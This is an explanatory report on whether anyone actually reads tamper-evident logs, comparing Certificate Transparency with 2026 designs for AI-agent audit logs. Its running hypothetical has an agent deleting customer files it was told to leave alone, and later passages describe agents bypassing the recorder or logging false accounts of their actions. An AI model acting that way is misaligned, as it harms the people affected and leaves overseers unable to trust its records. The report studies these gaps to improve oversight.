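# Who reads the audit logs of AI agents? Evidence from Certificate Transparency

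## What does an append-only log prove, and what does it leave to its readers?

An append-only log is a record that accepts new entries and exposes any later change to old ones. Cryptography lets outsiders check the record without trusting whoever keeps it. Certificate Transparency (CT), a large public example, is a system of logs that holds the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Many proposals would now record the actions of AI agents in similar logs. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages or calling other software, often without a person approving each step. An agent log records those actions, the inputs the agent received, the outputs it produced and any approvals a person gave. The formats of agent logs and the laws on keeping them vary.

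Tamper-evidence is easily confused with detection. A log is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can find out whether the record has changed since it was written. Detection means that someone able to act learns that a recorded event was misconduct, in time for it to matter.

Suppose a hosting company tells an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a customer's files that its instructions had put off limits. The log correctly records the command, the folder and the time, but nobody reads it. Five weeks later the customer asks for the files, which are gone from the company's backups because those go back only thirty days. Because the log is tamper-evident, the company can prove what the agent deleted and when, and that no employee altered the entry. But the company learned of the deletion only when the customer asked, too late to restore the files.

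Tampering is also detectable only after an entry reaches the log. If the agent had deleted the files through a channel the log did not cover, or if the logging software had misdescribed the command, the cryptography would have preserved the gap or the error just as well.

*SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of transparency systems built on logs, describes a gap between releasing information and anyone using it to sanction a party that misbehaves. This gap predates AI agents. The survey cites research on English local government, where accountability weakened after a duty to publish datasets replaced formal audits.

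### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. It does this using a certificate, a signed statement that binds a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. *Certificate Transparency*, the CT project's own guide at transparency.dev, explains that the CA can, for instance, ask the applicant to place a random value in the domain's public address records. Browsers come with a list of root certificates from CAs that their makers trust, and they accept any certificate whose chain of signatures leads back to one of those roots.

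The problem is the length of the list. In his 2014 article *Certificate Transparency*, Ben Laurie, one of the system's designers at Google, counts several hundred trusted parties, any of which can vouch for any domain name. A site owner who chooses a CA carefully is still exposed to the worst-run CA on the list. Misissuance means that a CA has issued a certificate against the rules, especially to someone who does not control the named site.

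A break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, prompted CT. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in for the Dutch government. An intruder breached the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's automated test for comparing issued certificates with its back-office records was out of order, so staff discovered the rogue certificates only when the test ran again on 19 July. They revoked the ones they could find.

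They missed one that covered every subdomain of google.com. Attackers used it for weeks to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar's own system had no record of the certificate's serial number, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011). The certificate came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a browser warning on a support forum. He saw the warning because he happened to be using Chrome, which had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates. Few other sites had that protection.

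On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers did the same. On 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but said the list was incomplete. DigiNotar had not promptly told its customers or the authorities about the attack. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this failure first among its criticisms.

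DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries could therefore hint at unauthorized actions, but their absence could not rule such actions out. Google, which had the strongest reason to object, had no record of DigiNotar's certificates to consult.

Laurie and Langley (2011) addressed both problems in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, a proposal published on 22 November 2011. Their goal was to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. The CA could still issue the certificate, but not in secret. Every public certificate would go into a public append-only log, browsers would reject certificates without proof of logging, and domain owners would watch the logs.

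*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the idea into a technical specification. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced it, but Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, knows of no implementation that has adopted the new version, so the 2013 design is the one that matters in practice.

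### How a Merkle tree exposes changes

CT uses a Merkle tree so that readers can check that a log has not rewritten its history without repeatedly downloading the whole log and comparing copies. The tree is built with a hash function, SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 32-byte value. The same input always gives the same value, and the design relies on nobody being able to find two different inputs that give the same value.

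In a log with eight entries, d0 to d7, the log software hashes each entry to get h0 to h7. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats these two steps until one value, the root R8, remains.

```
                     R8
                /           \
        h0123                   h4567
       /     \                 /     \
   h01         h23         h45         h67
  /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
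h0    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7
|     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
d0    d1    d2    d3    d4    d5    d6    d7
```

Change one letter of d2 and h2 changes, so h23 changes, so h0123 changes, and so does R8. (The specification also puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each joined pair before hashing, which stops anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry.)

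Now let d2 be the record of the deleted customer files, and suppose an investigator holds d2 and a trusted copy of R8. To prove that the log contains d2, the operator supplies three hashes: h3, h01 and h4567. The investigator then computes:

- h2 from d2 itself
- h23 from h2 and the supplied h3
- h0123 from the supplied h01 and h23
- R8 from h0123 and the supplied h4567

If the result equals the trusted R8, the entry is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof. It needs one hash per level, and each doubling of the log adds one level. A log with eight (2³) entries therefore needs three hashes, and a log with a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs about thirty, which take up less than a kilobyte.

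A consistency proof shows that an old tree is a prefix of a new one, with the old entries unchanged and in the same order, and new entries added only at the end. Suppose the investigator saved the root when the log had six entries. That root, R6, was the hash of h0123 and h45. The operator now supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The investigator hashes the first two together and checks that the result is R6, then hashes h45 with h67 to get h4567, hashes h0123 with h4567, and checks that the result is the new root, R8. Both calculations must use the same h0123 and h45, so if anyone had altered d2 between R6 and R8, no value of h0123 would fit both roots. These proofs are also short. For a billion entries, the specification's upper bound works out to 31 hashes.

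The log operator signs each root together with the tree's size and the time, producing a signed tree head. The signature keeps the operator from later denying that it issued the head. If no consistency proof can reconcile two signed heads, they are evidence of misbehaviour that anyone can verify, provided somebody holds both and compares them.

transparency.dev calls the log "tamper-proof", which overstates the case. An operator can alter its own database whenever it likes. It cannot do so and still produce proofs that match the roots that other people have saved.

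All this makes a log easy to check, but reading it still takes a lot of work. Hicks notes that looking up specific certificates in a tree of this kind takes a proof that grows in proportion to the log. Thirty hashes therefore can't show the owner of example.com that the log holds no unexpected certificates for that domain. The owner has to go through every entry or rely on someone who does, and Treitz puts the number of certificates that CAs issue at tens of millions a day. Even then, the tree can't show the owner whether a certificate is legitimate, because rogue certificates are hashed in the same way as proper ones.

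### One certificate, from CA to monitor

The owner of example.com asks a CA for a certificate, and the CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. The finished certificate should contain evidence of logging, but a log can give that evidence only for something it has already received. So the CA first makes a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker (the "poison extension") that makes browsers reject it. Under the 2013 specification, signing a precertificate is a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so misissuing either one is treated as equally serious.

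The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that the chain of signatures leads to a CA it recognises and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to include the certificate within the maximum merge delay, typically 24 hours. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows at most one minute for logs that use a newer interface. Operators have been moving to the newer type. Let's Encrypt, a CA that also runs logs, planned to shut down its older ones on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

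The original plan was to put the inclusion proof itself into the certificate, but producing the proof could take too long. A log has to run on machines in several places, and they must agree on the order of entries before anyone can compute a root. According to Laurie, that could take hours or even days when networks failed, and CAs would not accept the wait. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) calculates that if a log signed one tree a day, a new site would wait twelve hours on average for its certificate. Logs instead issue an SCT, a promise to include the certificate, which takes a fraction of a second. The browser must then trust the log operator to keep that promise, unless someone checks later.

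The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and delivers it to the site owner, who installs it like any other. When someone visits the site, the server sends the certificate, and the browser verifies the SCT signatures with the public keys of logs it recognises, without contacting the logs. If there are too few SCTs, the connection fails.

That refusal is now standard among the major browsers. Chrome requires two SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two different log operators. It stops enforcing the rule on an installation that has not received an updated list of logs for 70 days. Apple blocks connections on its platforms in the same way. Firefox later began enforcement on desktop computers with version 135, as Keeler announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Treitz also lists Edge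 and Brave among the browsers that enforce CT.

Meanwhile, the log adds the entry to its tree. A monitor, a service that downloads new entries and looks for suspicious ones, finds a certificate for example.com and alerts the owner if the owner has subscribed. The owner recognises the request from the day before and does nothing.

A misissued certificate goes through every step before the last in the same way as a properly issued one. The log accepts it because the log checks only whether the chain of signatures is valid. The browser accepts it too. Laurie and colleagues state in the specification that logs neither prevent nor detect misissuance, and that they rely on interested parties, such as domain owners, to watch and act. An SCT indicates to the browser that the domain's owner has had, or soon will have, a chance to notice the certificate. But the owner may not have looked, and the CA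 may refuse to revoke the certificate.

Laurie mentions a preventive design, in which the log would withhold its proof until monitors had seen the new certificate and had time to act on it. This design would have been slower than the version that CAs had already turned down.

If every browser had enforced CT in July 2011, browsers would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate unless it was logged. If the intruder had logged it, then with a 24-hour merge delay it would have been public by 11 July, about seven weeks before the Gmail user's post. (Colluding with a log operator would have given the intruder another route, though Laurie and Langley expected that to come to light eventually.) The seven weeks would have helped only if someone at Google, or someone working for Google, had read the entry. The browser rule forces CAs to log certificates, but nothing in CT forces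 anyone to read the logs.

### Who does what

Four roles besides the CA and the browser keep the system going, and they need quite different knowledge.

The log operator answers requests for entries and proofs, and signs tree heads. Operators do not vet certificates for honesty, but they reject those that lead back to no recognised CA so that people can still monitor the log. Laurie argues that a log "may as well not exist" if it fills with so much junk that nobody can feasibly watch it.

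Monitors read the log's entries. Anyone can run a monitor, and companies sell monitoring to domain owners. Any competent reader can spot some faults, such as a certificate that breaks a technical standard or carries powers it should not have. A reader usually cannot spot the most dangerous kind, because a certificate for example.com that a thief obtained can look just like one the owner ordered. Only the owner knows which orders were real, so, as Treitz observes, whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the monitor's customer knows. Even a monitor that works perfectly depends on someone at the customer's company to open the alert and remember which certificates the company ordered.

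The auditor checks whether the log's operator keeps the promises in its SCTs and whether each new tree extends the old one. Monitors often do this as well, since they download the entries anyway. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes the checker Google runs for Chrome. It tests logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, in some cases in near real time, and Chrome's security engineers take turns handling what it finds, aiming to respond within 24 hours. An auditor does not need to understand the entries, so in the case of the deleted files, an auditor could have checked the agent log every hour for five weeks and correctly reported nothing wrong with the log.

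The root program is the group at a browser or operating-system maker that decides which CAs its software trusts. A CA can revoke a single bad certificate, but when the CA itself is the problem, the root program is the one that can punish it, because a CA that browsers do not trust has little to sell. The root program can also set conditions in advance. In 2026 DigiCert, a large CA, told its customers that it would log every public website certificate, including test certificates, because Chrome's root program required all CAs to do so by 15 June. Monitors and auditors cannot give such an order, but they can bring evidence to the root program, and people at a handful of software companies then decide whether to act on it.

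## What do agent logs record, and who must keep or read them?

Certificate logs all record certificates, in a format that CAs and browsers agreed on long ago. Developers of agent logs have no such agreement, and five designs from 2026 differ even on which events to record.

Three of the five are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which also published the CT specification. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a general format for logging what agents do. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a package of files that a company can send to anyone who wants to check one session of an agent's work. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) adapts CT's tree to a public log of agents' identities.

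None of these three drafts is a standard, although two have the word "standard" in their full titles. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it, and each carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". These versions expired between September and November 2026. The drafts also have unresolved problems. Hood, for example, requires the log entry that announces a new agent to include the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its identity document. But the identity document must already contain the log's receipt for that entry, so as written neither can be created first.

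The other two designs exist as software. Microsoft's *Tutorial 04 — Audit Logging & Compliance* explains the logging part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, a package for developers who build agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype of about 1,500 lines of code and reports its measured performance.

| Design | What an entry holds | Who signs | Where the summary goes | Named readers |
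|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | One step of the agent's work, with hashes in place of inputs and outputs | The agent, optionally | A separate append-only system of the operator's choice (recommended) | National authorities, who may receive exports |
| AIVS (Stone) | One action, with its inputs, outputs, cost and any error | Whoever holds the key in the package, optionally | Inside the package | Anyone who receives the package |
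| AGTP-LOG (Hood) | The creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation or revocation of an agent's identity | The platform that issued the identity and runs the log | The log's public web address | Monitors and witnesses, whose duties a later version is to define |
| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | One action or policy decision, with the resource, the outcome and the rule that applied | The operator, with a secret key, when it stores the log in a file | No set place | "External auditors" |
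| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | One action in eight parts, from the agent's proposal to the effect | The recorder's blockchain account, which signs each summary | A public blockchain | The parties to a dispute and a neutral third party |

Hood's log would contain nothing about the customer files that the hosting company's agent deleted. If the platform later suspended the agent, the log would record the suspension and whatever reason the platform chose to give.

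None of the five designs gives anyone the job that monitors have in CT, which is to look for suspicious entries. Hood's "monitor" checks whether the log's summaries are consistent, which is the auditor's job in CT. Sharif requires an alert to the operator of a high-risk system within an hour if the hashes stop matching, but requires none for an entry that describes harm. Microsoft's design comes closest to having a CT-style monitor. Its toolkit has an entry type for agents that an anomaly detector has flagged, and its tutorial includes sample searches, such as one for every tool call that a policy blocked in the past day, but someone at the company still has to run them.

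### One entry, step by step

In Sharif's example, a payment agent sends £500 in a session that lasts 1.21 seconds and produces six records: the start of the session, a call to a sanctions-screening service, the service's reply, a decision to approve the payment, the payment, and the end of the session. The fifth record, the payment, is built as follows.

1. The agent calls a tool named "payment_transfer". Its logging software opens a new record with a random identifier, the time, the agent's name and version, and the session's identifier.
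2. The software labels the record a tool call. It adds the tool's name, the address of the payment server and the type of credential that the agent used.
3. It hashes the payment instructions and stores only the hash. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy.
4. It enters the outcome, "success", and a trust level of L2, which means that an outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity.
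5. It takes the whole fourth record, arranges it in a fixed form so that the same content always gives the same bytes, hashes it with SHA-256 and stores the result in the fifth record.
6. If the operator has turned signatures on, the agent signs the fifth record with its own private key.
7. The sixth record stores the hash of the fifth. Because it closes the session, it also holds a session hash, which the software computes from all the earlier links.

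The result is a hash chain, a simpler relative of the Merkle tree. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes only the fourth record, the hash stored in the fifth no longer matches.

The fifth record shows that the agent called the payment tool and that the call succeeded, but not who received the money. The £500 sum appears only because the decision record includes a cost estimate. To find the recipient, the reader needs the raw instructions, which the operator may keep in a separate system with its own access rules. The example also has no record of the payment server's reply, although the format has a record type for replies. The only sign that money moved is the word "success" in a record that the agent's own software wrote.

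The stored hash of the sanctions check's parameters starts with the same sixteen digits as the SHA-256 hash of an empty input. Sharif presumably used a placeholder. In a real log, those digits would suggest that the agent had screened nobody and received the answer "clear", yet every link in the chain would still verify.

The record does not name the person who asked for the payment either. This gap is common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

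An Agent Flight Recorder entry would tell a reader more. Its eight parts are:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that the software checked, and the verdict
- any human approval, with the approver's identity and the prompt that person saw
- the exact command that ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier outputs that the agent had drawn on, and whether it was working in a test or a live system
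- the versions of the code
- the agent or organisation that delegated the task

In the case of the deleted files, a reader of the log could see whether the model had proposed deleting the folder, whether any rule covered the deletion, and whether a person had approved it. The log's contents are encrypted by default. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive keys for only those three, which protects everyone else's data. But an outsider therefore cannot browse the log for trouble and has to know which events to ask about.

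Stone and Microsoft keep inputs in readable form but remove passwords and similar secrets. Readable inputs make their logs easier to search but more damaging if they leak.

### What a hash chain proves when only the operator holds it

Suppose the hosting company keeps its agent's hash chain on its own server, and nobody else has a copy of any of the hashes. Five weeks after the deletion, the customer complains. An employee edits the entry to name a harmless folder, then recomputes that entry's hash and every later one. The new chain is as valid as the old one. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, about 48 millionths of a second per entry, rebuilding 10,000 entries would take roughly half a second.

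Signatures help only if the employee cannot sign entries. Sharif argues that signatures stop even the system that stores the log from changing records unnoticed. That is true if the store belongs to someone else, but a company that runs its own agent will usually have access to the agent's key too. Microsoft's file storage uses the same secret key to sign entries and to check them, so an auditor who receives the key to check the log could also forge it. In the tutorial's sample code for storing entries in a database, the integrity check is a stub that always reports success, and a comment leaves the real check for the developer to write.

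The employee could alter an AIVS log without even rebuilding the chain. Stone's hash covers seven fields of each entry: its number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the inputs, the outputs and the error message. The employee could therefore change the name of the deleted folder in a text editor, and the checking program would still report an intact chain. The signature would also remain valid, because it covers only the hashes. Stone's stated goal is to make any change to a recorded action detectable, but the format does not do this for the fields left out of the hash. The checking program also comes inside the package, so a careful recipient would use a separate copy.

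Omitting an event takes no cryptographic work. The log will lack any action that bypasses the logging software and any event that the operator discards before the software hashes it. The next entry links to the last one recorded, so the chain has no gap. Stone lists completeness among the properties that AIVS proves, but the hashes can show only that no entry disappeared after joining the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues more carefully state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

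An agent that writes its own log entries can record that it "removed temporary files" when it removed a customer's archive. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain. An agent that isn't malicious can also record something false, because it may be wrong about what its command did.

Hood proposes that the platform sign the entries, so that an agent cannot forge its own record. Readers must then trust the platform, which both writes the statements and runs the log. Hood accepts that a compromised platform could sign false statements or backdate them.

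An outside checkpoint addresses the first of these weaknesses, the rebuilt chain. The operator regularly gives the latest hash to someone it does not control, or publishes the hash where it cannot be withdrawn. If the hosting company had done this on the night of the deletion, its rebuilt chain five weeks later would not have produced the same hash, and anyone who compared the two would have seen the mismatch. The company could still have rewritten the entry before that night's checkpoint.

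A checkpoint does not fix omissions or false descriptions, so an investigator needs a second source to catch them. The file server may have its own record of the deletion, and a bank will have its own record of a payment. Sharif recommends comparing timestamps with those of the services the agent called, but only to catch a manipulated clock.

A related approach is to record the agent's actions outside the agent. Agent Flight Recorder sits between the agent and its tools and records each call directly, so the log does not depend on the agent's own account. The agent can still avoid being recorded if it finds a route around the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest passing all tool calls through a checkpoint that runs on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. They have not built this, and they expect some ways around it to remain.

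### What outside checkpoints catch and cost

Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system one layer at a time and tested each version on artificial logs. They started with plain logging, then added structured entries, a hash chain and a Merkle tree for every 100 events. The last layer put a 32-byte summary of each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each summary incorporates the previous one, so a missing batch would be detectable.

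In a tampering test at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, the hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits, nine of ten deletions, and every swap of two entries. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because there was no later event to check against. The Merkle tree exposed both.

These results overstate how well the chain detects tampering, because the attacker in those tests changed an entry without updating the later hashes. The researchers also tried an attack closer to what a dishonest operator would do, recording a complete and consistent alternative history. The chain and the tree exposed none of the ten alternative histories, but comparison with the blockchain summaries exposed them all.

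This protection requires little extra time or storage. The full system took a median of 47.6 millionths of a second per event, against 20.3 for plain logging. The paper's abstract says the system adds about 48, but that is the total. Entries grew from 272 bytes to 512. About one event in a hundred took some 30 thousandths of a second because the recorder had to prepare and sign a blockchain transaction, which a production system could largely do in the background. A small trial on 38 events from real coding agents showed the same general pattern, with lower times.

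The researchers estimate that recording a checkpoint every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-fee blockchain built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next checkpoint. A checkpoint every ten events would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-fee blockchain to about $23. These figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates, but they would be small for most companies even if they were ten times higher.

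Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. If both sides have agreed in advance on a transparency log or a timestamping service, they say, that may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They did not measure these alternatives. They think a blockchain is mainly useful in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust.

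The researchers also planted failures in the logs and then searched for them. When they looked for the moment a safety rule had assessed a destructive command, a plain text search returned 79 matches, only one of them right, while a search of the structured entries returned only the right one. For a question about delegation, text search returned 13 matches, and again only one was right. A structured format can therefore save an investigator a lot of work, at least when the investigator knows what to look for. The researchers knew because they had written both the failures and the questions. They also compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature commercial product.

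One paper acknowledges that an operator could delay its checkpoints to gain time, and that somebody would have to be watching to notice. It proposes that operators put down a deposit that outsiders could claim by proving fraud, "ensuring someone does verify what anyone can".

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject, but its main logging duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems. People who write about agent logs often overstate its reach. Under the 2024 text, these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

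| Duty | Who must do it | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate: build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider | 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months | Provider and deployer | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor the system in use | Deployer | 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
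| Monitor: collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Provider | 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hand over logs when an authority makes a reasoned request | Provider | 21 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Sharif wrote the Agent Audit Trail draft for a deadline of 2 August 2026, which no longer applies to most of these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, sets the December 2027 date for systems in listed fields such as hiring and education, and the August 2028 date for AI that falls under EU product-safety law.

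The amendment did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the article's monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably applies to few systems before December 2027.

Many agents will never come under these duties. As Surapani and colleagues point out, working in a listed field does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Act exempts systems that perform, for example, a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, if they do not materially influence a decision or profile people. An agent that ranks job applicants could well qualify as high-risk, but one that frees up disk space for a hosting company probably would not. The Act's high-risk rules would then not require the company to log the deletion.

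The Act does not require tamper-evidence either. Article 12 requires only automatic recording that makes the system's operation traceable. Bindschaedler and colleagues read it that way, and Surapani and colleagues note that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the architecture open. An ordinary database could be enough. Hood overstates the requirement in writing that Article 12 calls for "cryptographically verifiable provenance". Sharif's compliance checklist also overstates what the article requires, because it lists as general requirements several items, such as a record of the reference database, that apply only to systems for remote biometric identification.

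Keeping the logs should be easy. Sharif estimates that an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes of storage a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The monitoring duties come closest to requiring someone to read the logs. Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, according to the original wording in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024). Logs are an obvious source, but a provider could rely on complaints, test results and summary statistics without ever opening the log entry for a particular action. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions for use, so whether anyone at a deployer has to read log entries depends largely on those instructions. The duty to hand over logs applies only when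 an authority requests them, and an authority has little reason to do so if it hasn't heard of a problem.

### The Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask for more in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The agenda is not binding and describes itself as "not a policy document". A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The third is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards.

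Under the Consensus, the developer generates the log, which should cover inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Two of the designs above conflict with this. Sharif allows only a hash of the reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may expose private or proprietary information, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. A developer using either design would have to keep the reasoning elsewhere to follow the Consensus.

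Deployers have to protect the log and make it tamper-evident, though the principle sets no minimum period for keeping it. They should also monitor the log data and set up alerts to support incident response. This is closer to a duty to read the log than anything in the AI Act, because it concerns the log itself and someone is expected to react. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' records consistent. Bengio and colleagues describe regulators as converging on tamper-evident logs, which goes further than the text of Article 12.

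The principle has no procedure for handing over logs when authorities request them. It does recommend that developers give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf, and cites an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of actions that users can check. A user knows what the task was and may spot an action that no outside auditor would question. But in the case of the deleted files, the agent's user is the hosting company, so the customer, who would have recognised the loss at once, would have no ledger to check.

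## Who reads the certificate logs?

CT's design includes monitors that read the logs, but it doesn't require anyone to run one. About a dozen public services now download the logs and either let people search them or send out alerts. Most site owners who watch for rogue certificates use one of these services because reading the logs directly is too much work. The number of owners who watch at all is unknown.

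### A census of readers

CT's designers expected site owners to watch the logs, and some have tried. The Tor Project's *monitor certificate transparency logs*, an entry in the issue tracker of the group behind the Tor anonymity network, calls the task "a surprisingly hard problem" because the logs are huge and always changing. Tor also renews its certificates regularly, and its administrators did not want an alert each time, so the software would have to recognise the ones Tor had ordered. Debian, which publishes a free operating system, had a working set-up that used Cert Spotter, a monitor from the company SSLMate, to find new certificates for its domain and compared them with the certificates Debian already held.

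Most domain owners rely on a third party to search the logs. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counted twelve third-party monitors, two of which had already closed. The table lists the main services and includes some later developments.

| Service | Run by | What it offers | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | Sectigo, a CA | Free search | Running in April 2025, but far behind on one log |
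| Cert Spotter | SSLMate | Search and alerts, with charges for heavy use | Running in April 2025, with no backlog on that log |
| Censys | Censys, a security data company | Search, with charges for heavy use | Running in April 2026 |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare, a network company | Alerts for its customers, public statistics | Publishing statistics in 2026 |
| Facebook | Facebook | Free search and alerts, with a Facebook login | Listed as running in 2024 |
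| Entrust Search | Entrust, a CA | Free search | Listed as running in 2024 |
| DigiCert, EZMonitor, Hardenize, Report URI | Four separate companies | Alerts only | Listed as running in 2024 |
| CertObserver | CertObserver | Free search, paid alerts | New in June 2026 |
| Google | Google | Free search | Closed by 2024 |
| CT-Observatory | CT-Observatory | Monitoring | Closed in September 2018 |

CertObserver is the newest monitor. In *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors*, Meller (2026) asked the CT project to list it and said it also recalculates each log's root from the entries it downloads, which is an auditor's job.

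Some operators, such as Sectigo, offer a free service at their own expense, while Censys and SSLMate charge their heavier users. When Sun and colleagues did their tests, Censys charged four cents a search after the first 250 in a month, and SSLMate charged about a fifth of a cent after the first ten in an hour. A small site could search either one for free, but free services come with few guarantees. Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a CT mailing list what protects an owner whose monitor misses a certificate. Matt Palmer, who once ran a log, answered that the contract does, and that an owner whose contract does not promise complete results has "no legitimate reason for complaint". A company that runs a monitor may still fail to watch its own names, as Cloudflare did when it missed certificates for one of its own addresses.

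The CA Let's Encrypt runs a program called ct-woodpecker, which checks whether logs are stable and follow the rules. Google's root program also checks that the logs work properly, while Mozilla's uses them for revocation. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, by Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, explains that Mozilla combines the logs with CAs' lists of revoked certificates to build a compact file that Firefox uses to decide which certificates to refuse. Ferry and colleagues, who work at Google and the security company GitGuardian, also searched the logs for certificates that matched 945,560 private keys leaked on public code-sharing sites.

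Some people also read the logs to find phishing domains. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) searched for names that imitated five well-known services and found more than 126,000 suspicious ones, including a domain that started with "paypal.com" and ended in ".money". The certificate for such a domain is usually not misissued, because the person who ordered it controls the domain. Facebook and SSLMate offered alerts for these look-alikes.

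A few individuals do work that no institution has taken on. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) announced a public page that shows how CAs spread their certificates among the logs. Valsorda built it because he could not find the data anywhere convenient. He has also worked to preserve old logs. Log operators have no duty to keep expired certificates online, and the best collection of old logs was a set of mirrors that Google paid for. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) explains that he thought Google could not keep paying for them forever, so he started copying old logs to the Internet Archive. Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, looks for CAs' technical mistakes as well as for customers' certificates. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* (agwa.name) reports that in one week he found 16 CAs that had issued certificates some browsers would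 reject.

No monitor or researcher seems to have published how many site owners subscribe to alerts. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from 2025, when Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails warning 1,706 organisations and individuals that the private keys to their certificates had leaked. By October they had 54 answers. They call this 9% of the entities contacted, which fits the 600 companies they had identified by name but not the full 1,706. Even among companies they had identified with near certainty, only 36% replied. Owners who have signed up for alerts are presumably more attentive than people who receive unsolicited emails from strangers, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a correct warning will usually reach someone who deals with it.

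### Why owners delegate

The logs have grown quickly. In *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, Li, Lin and colleagues measured 50 working logs in October 2018. Since June, those logs had taken in 7.8 million entries a day, or about 44 gigabytes. Chrome then required every certificate to be in a Google log, so an owner could have skipped many duplicates by reading only the nine logs that Google both ran and approved. Those nine still took in 28 gigabytes a day. By 2020 the 42 logs that Apple approved were taking in 10.8 million entries a day.

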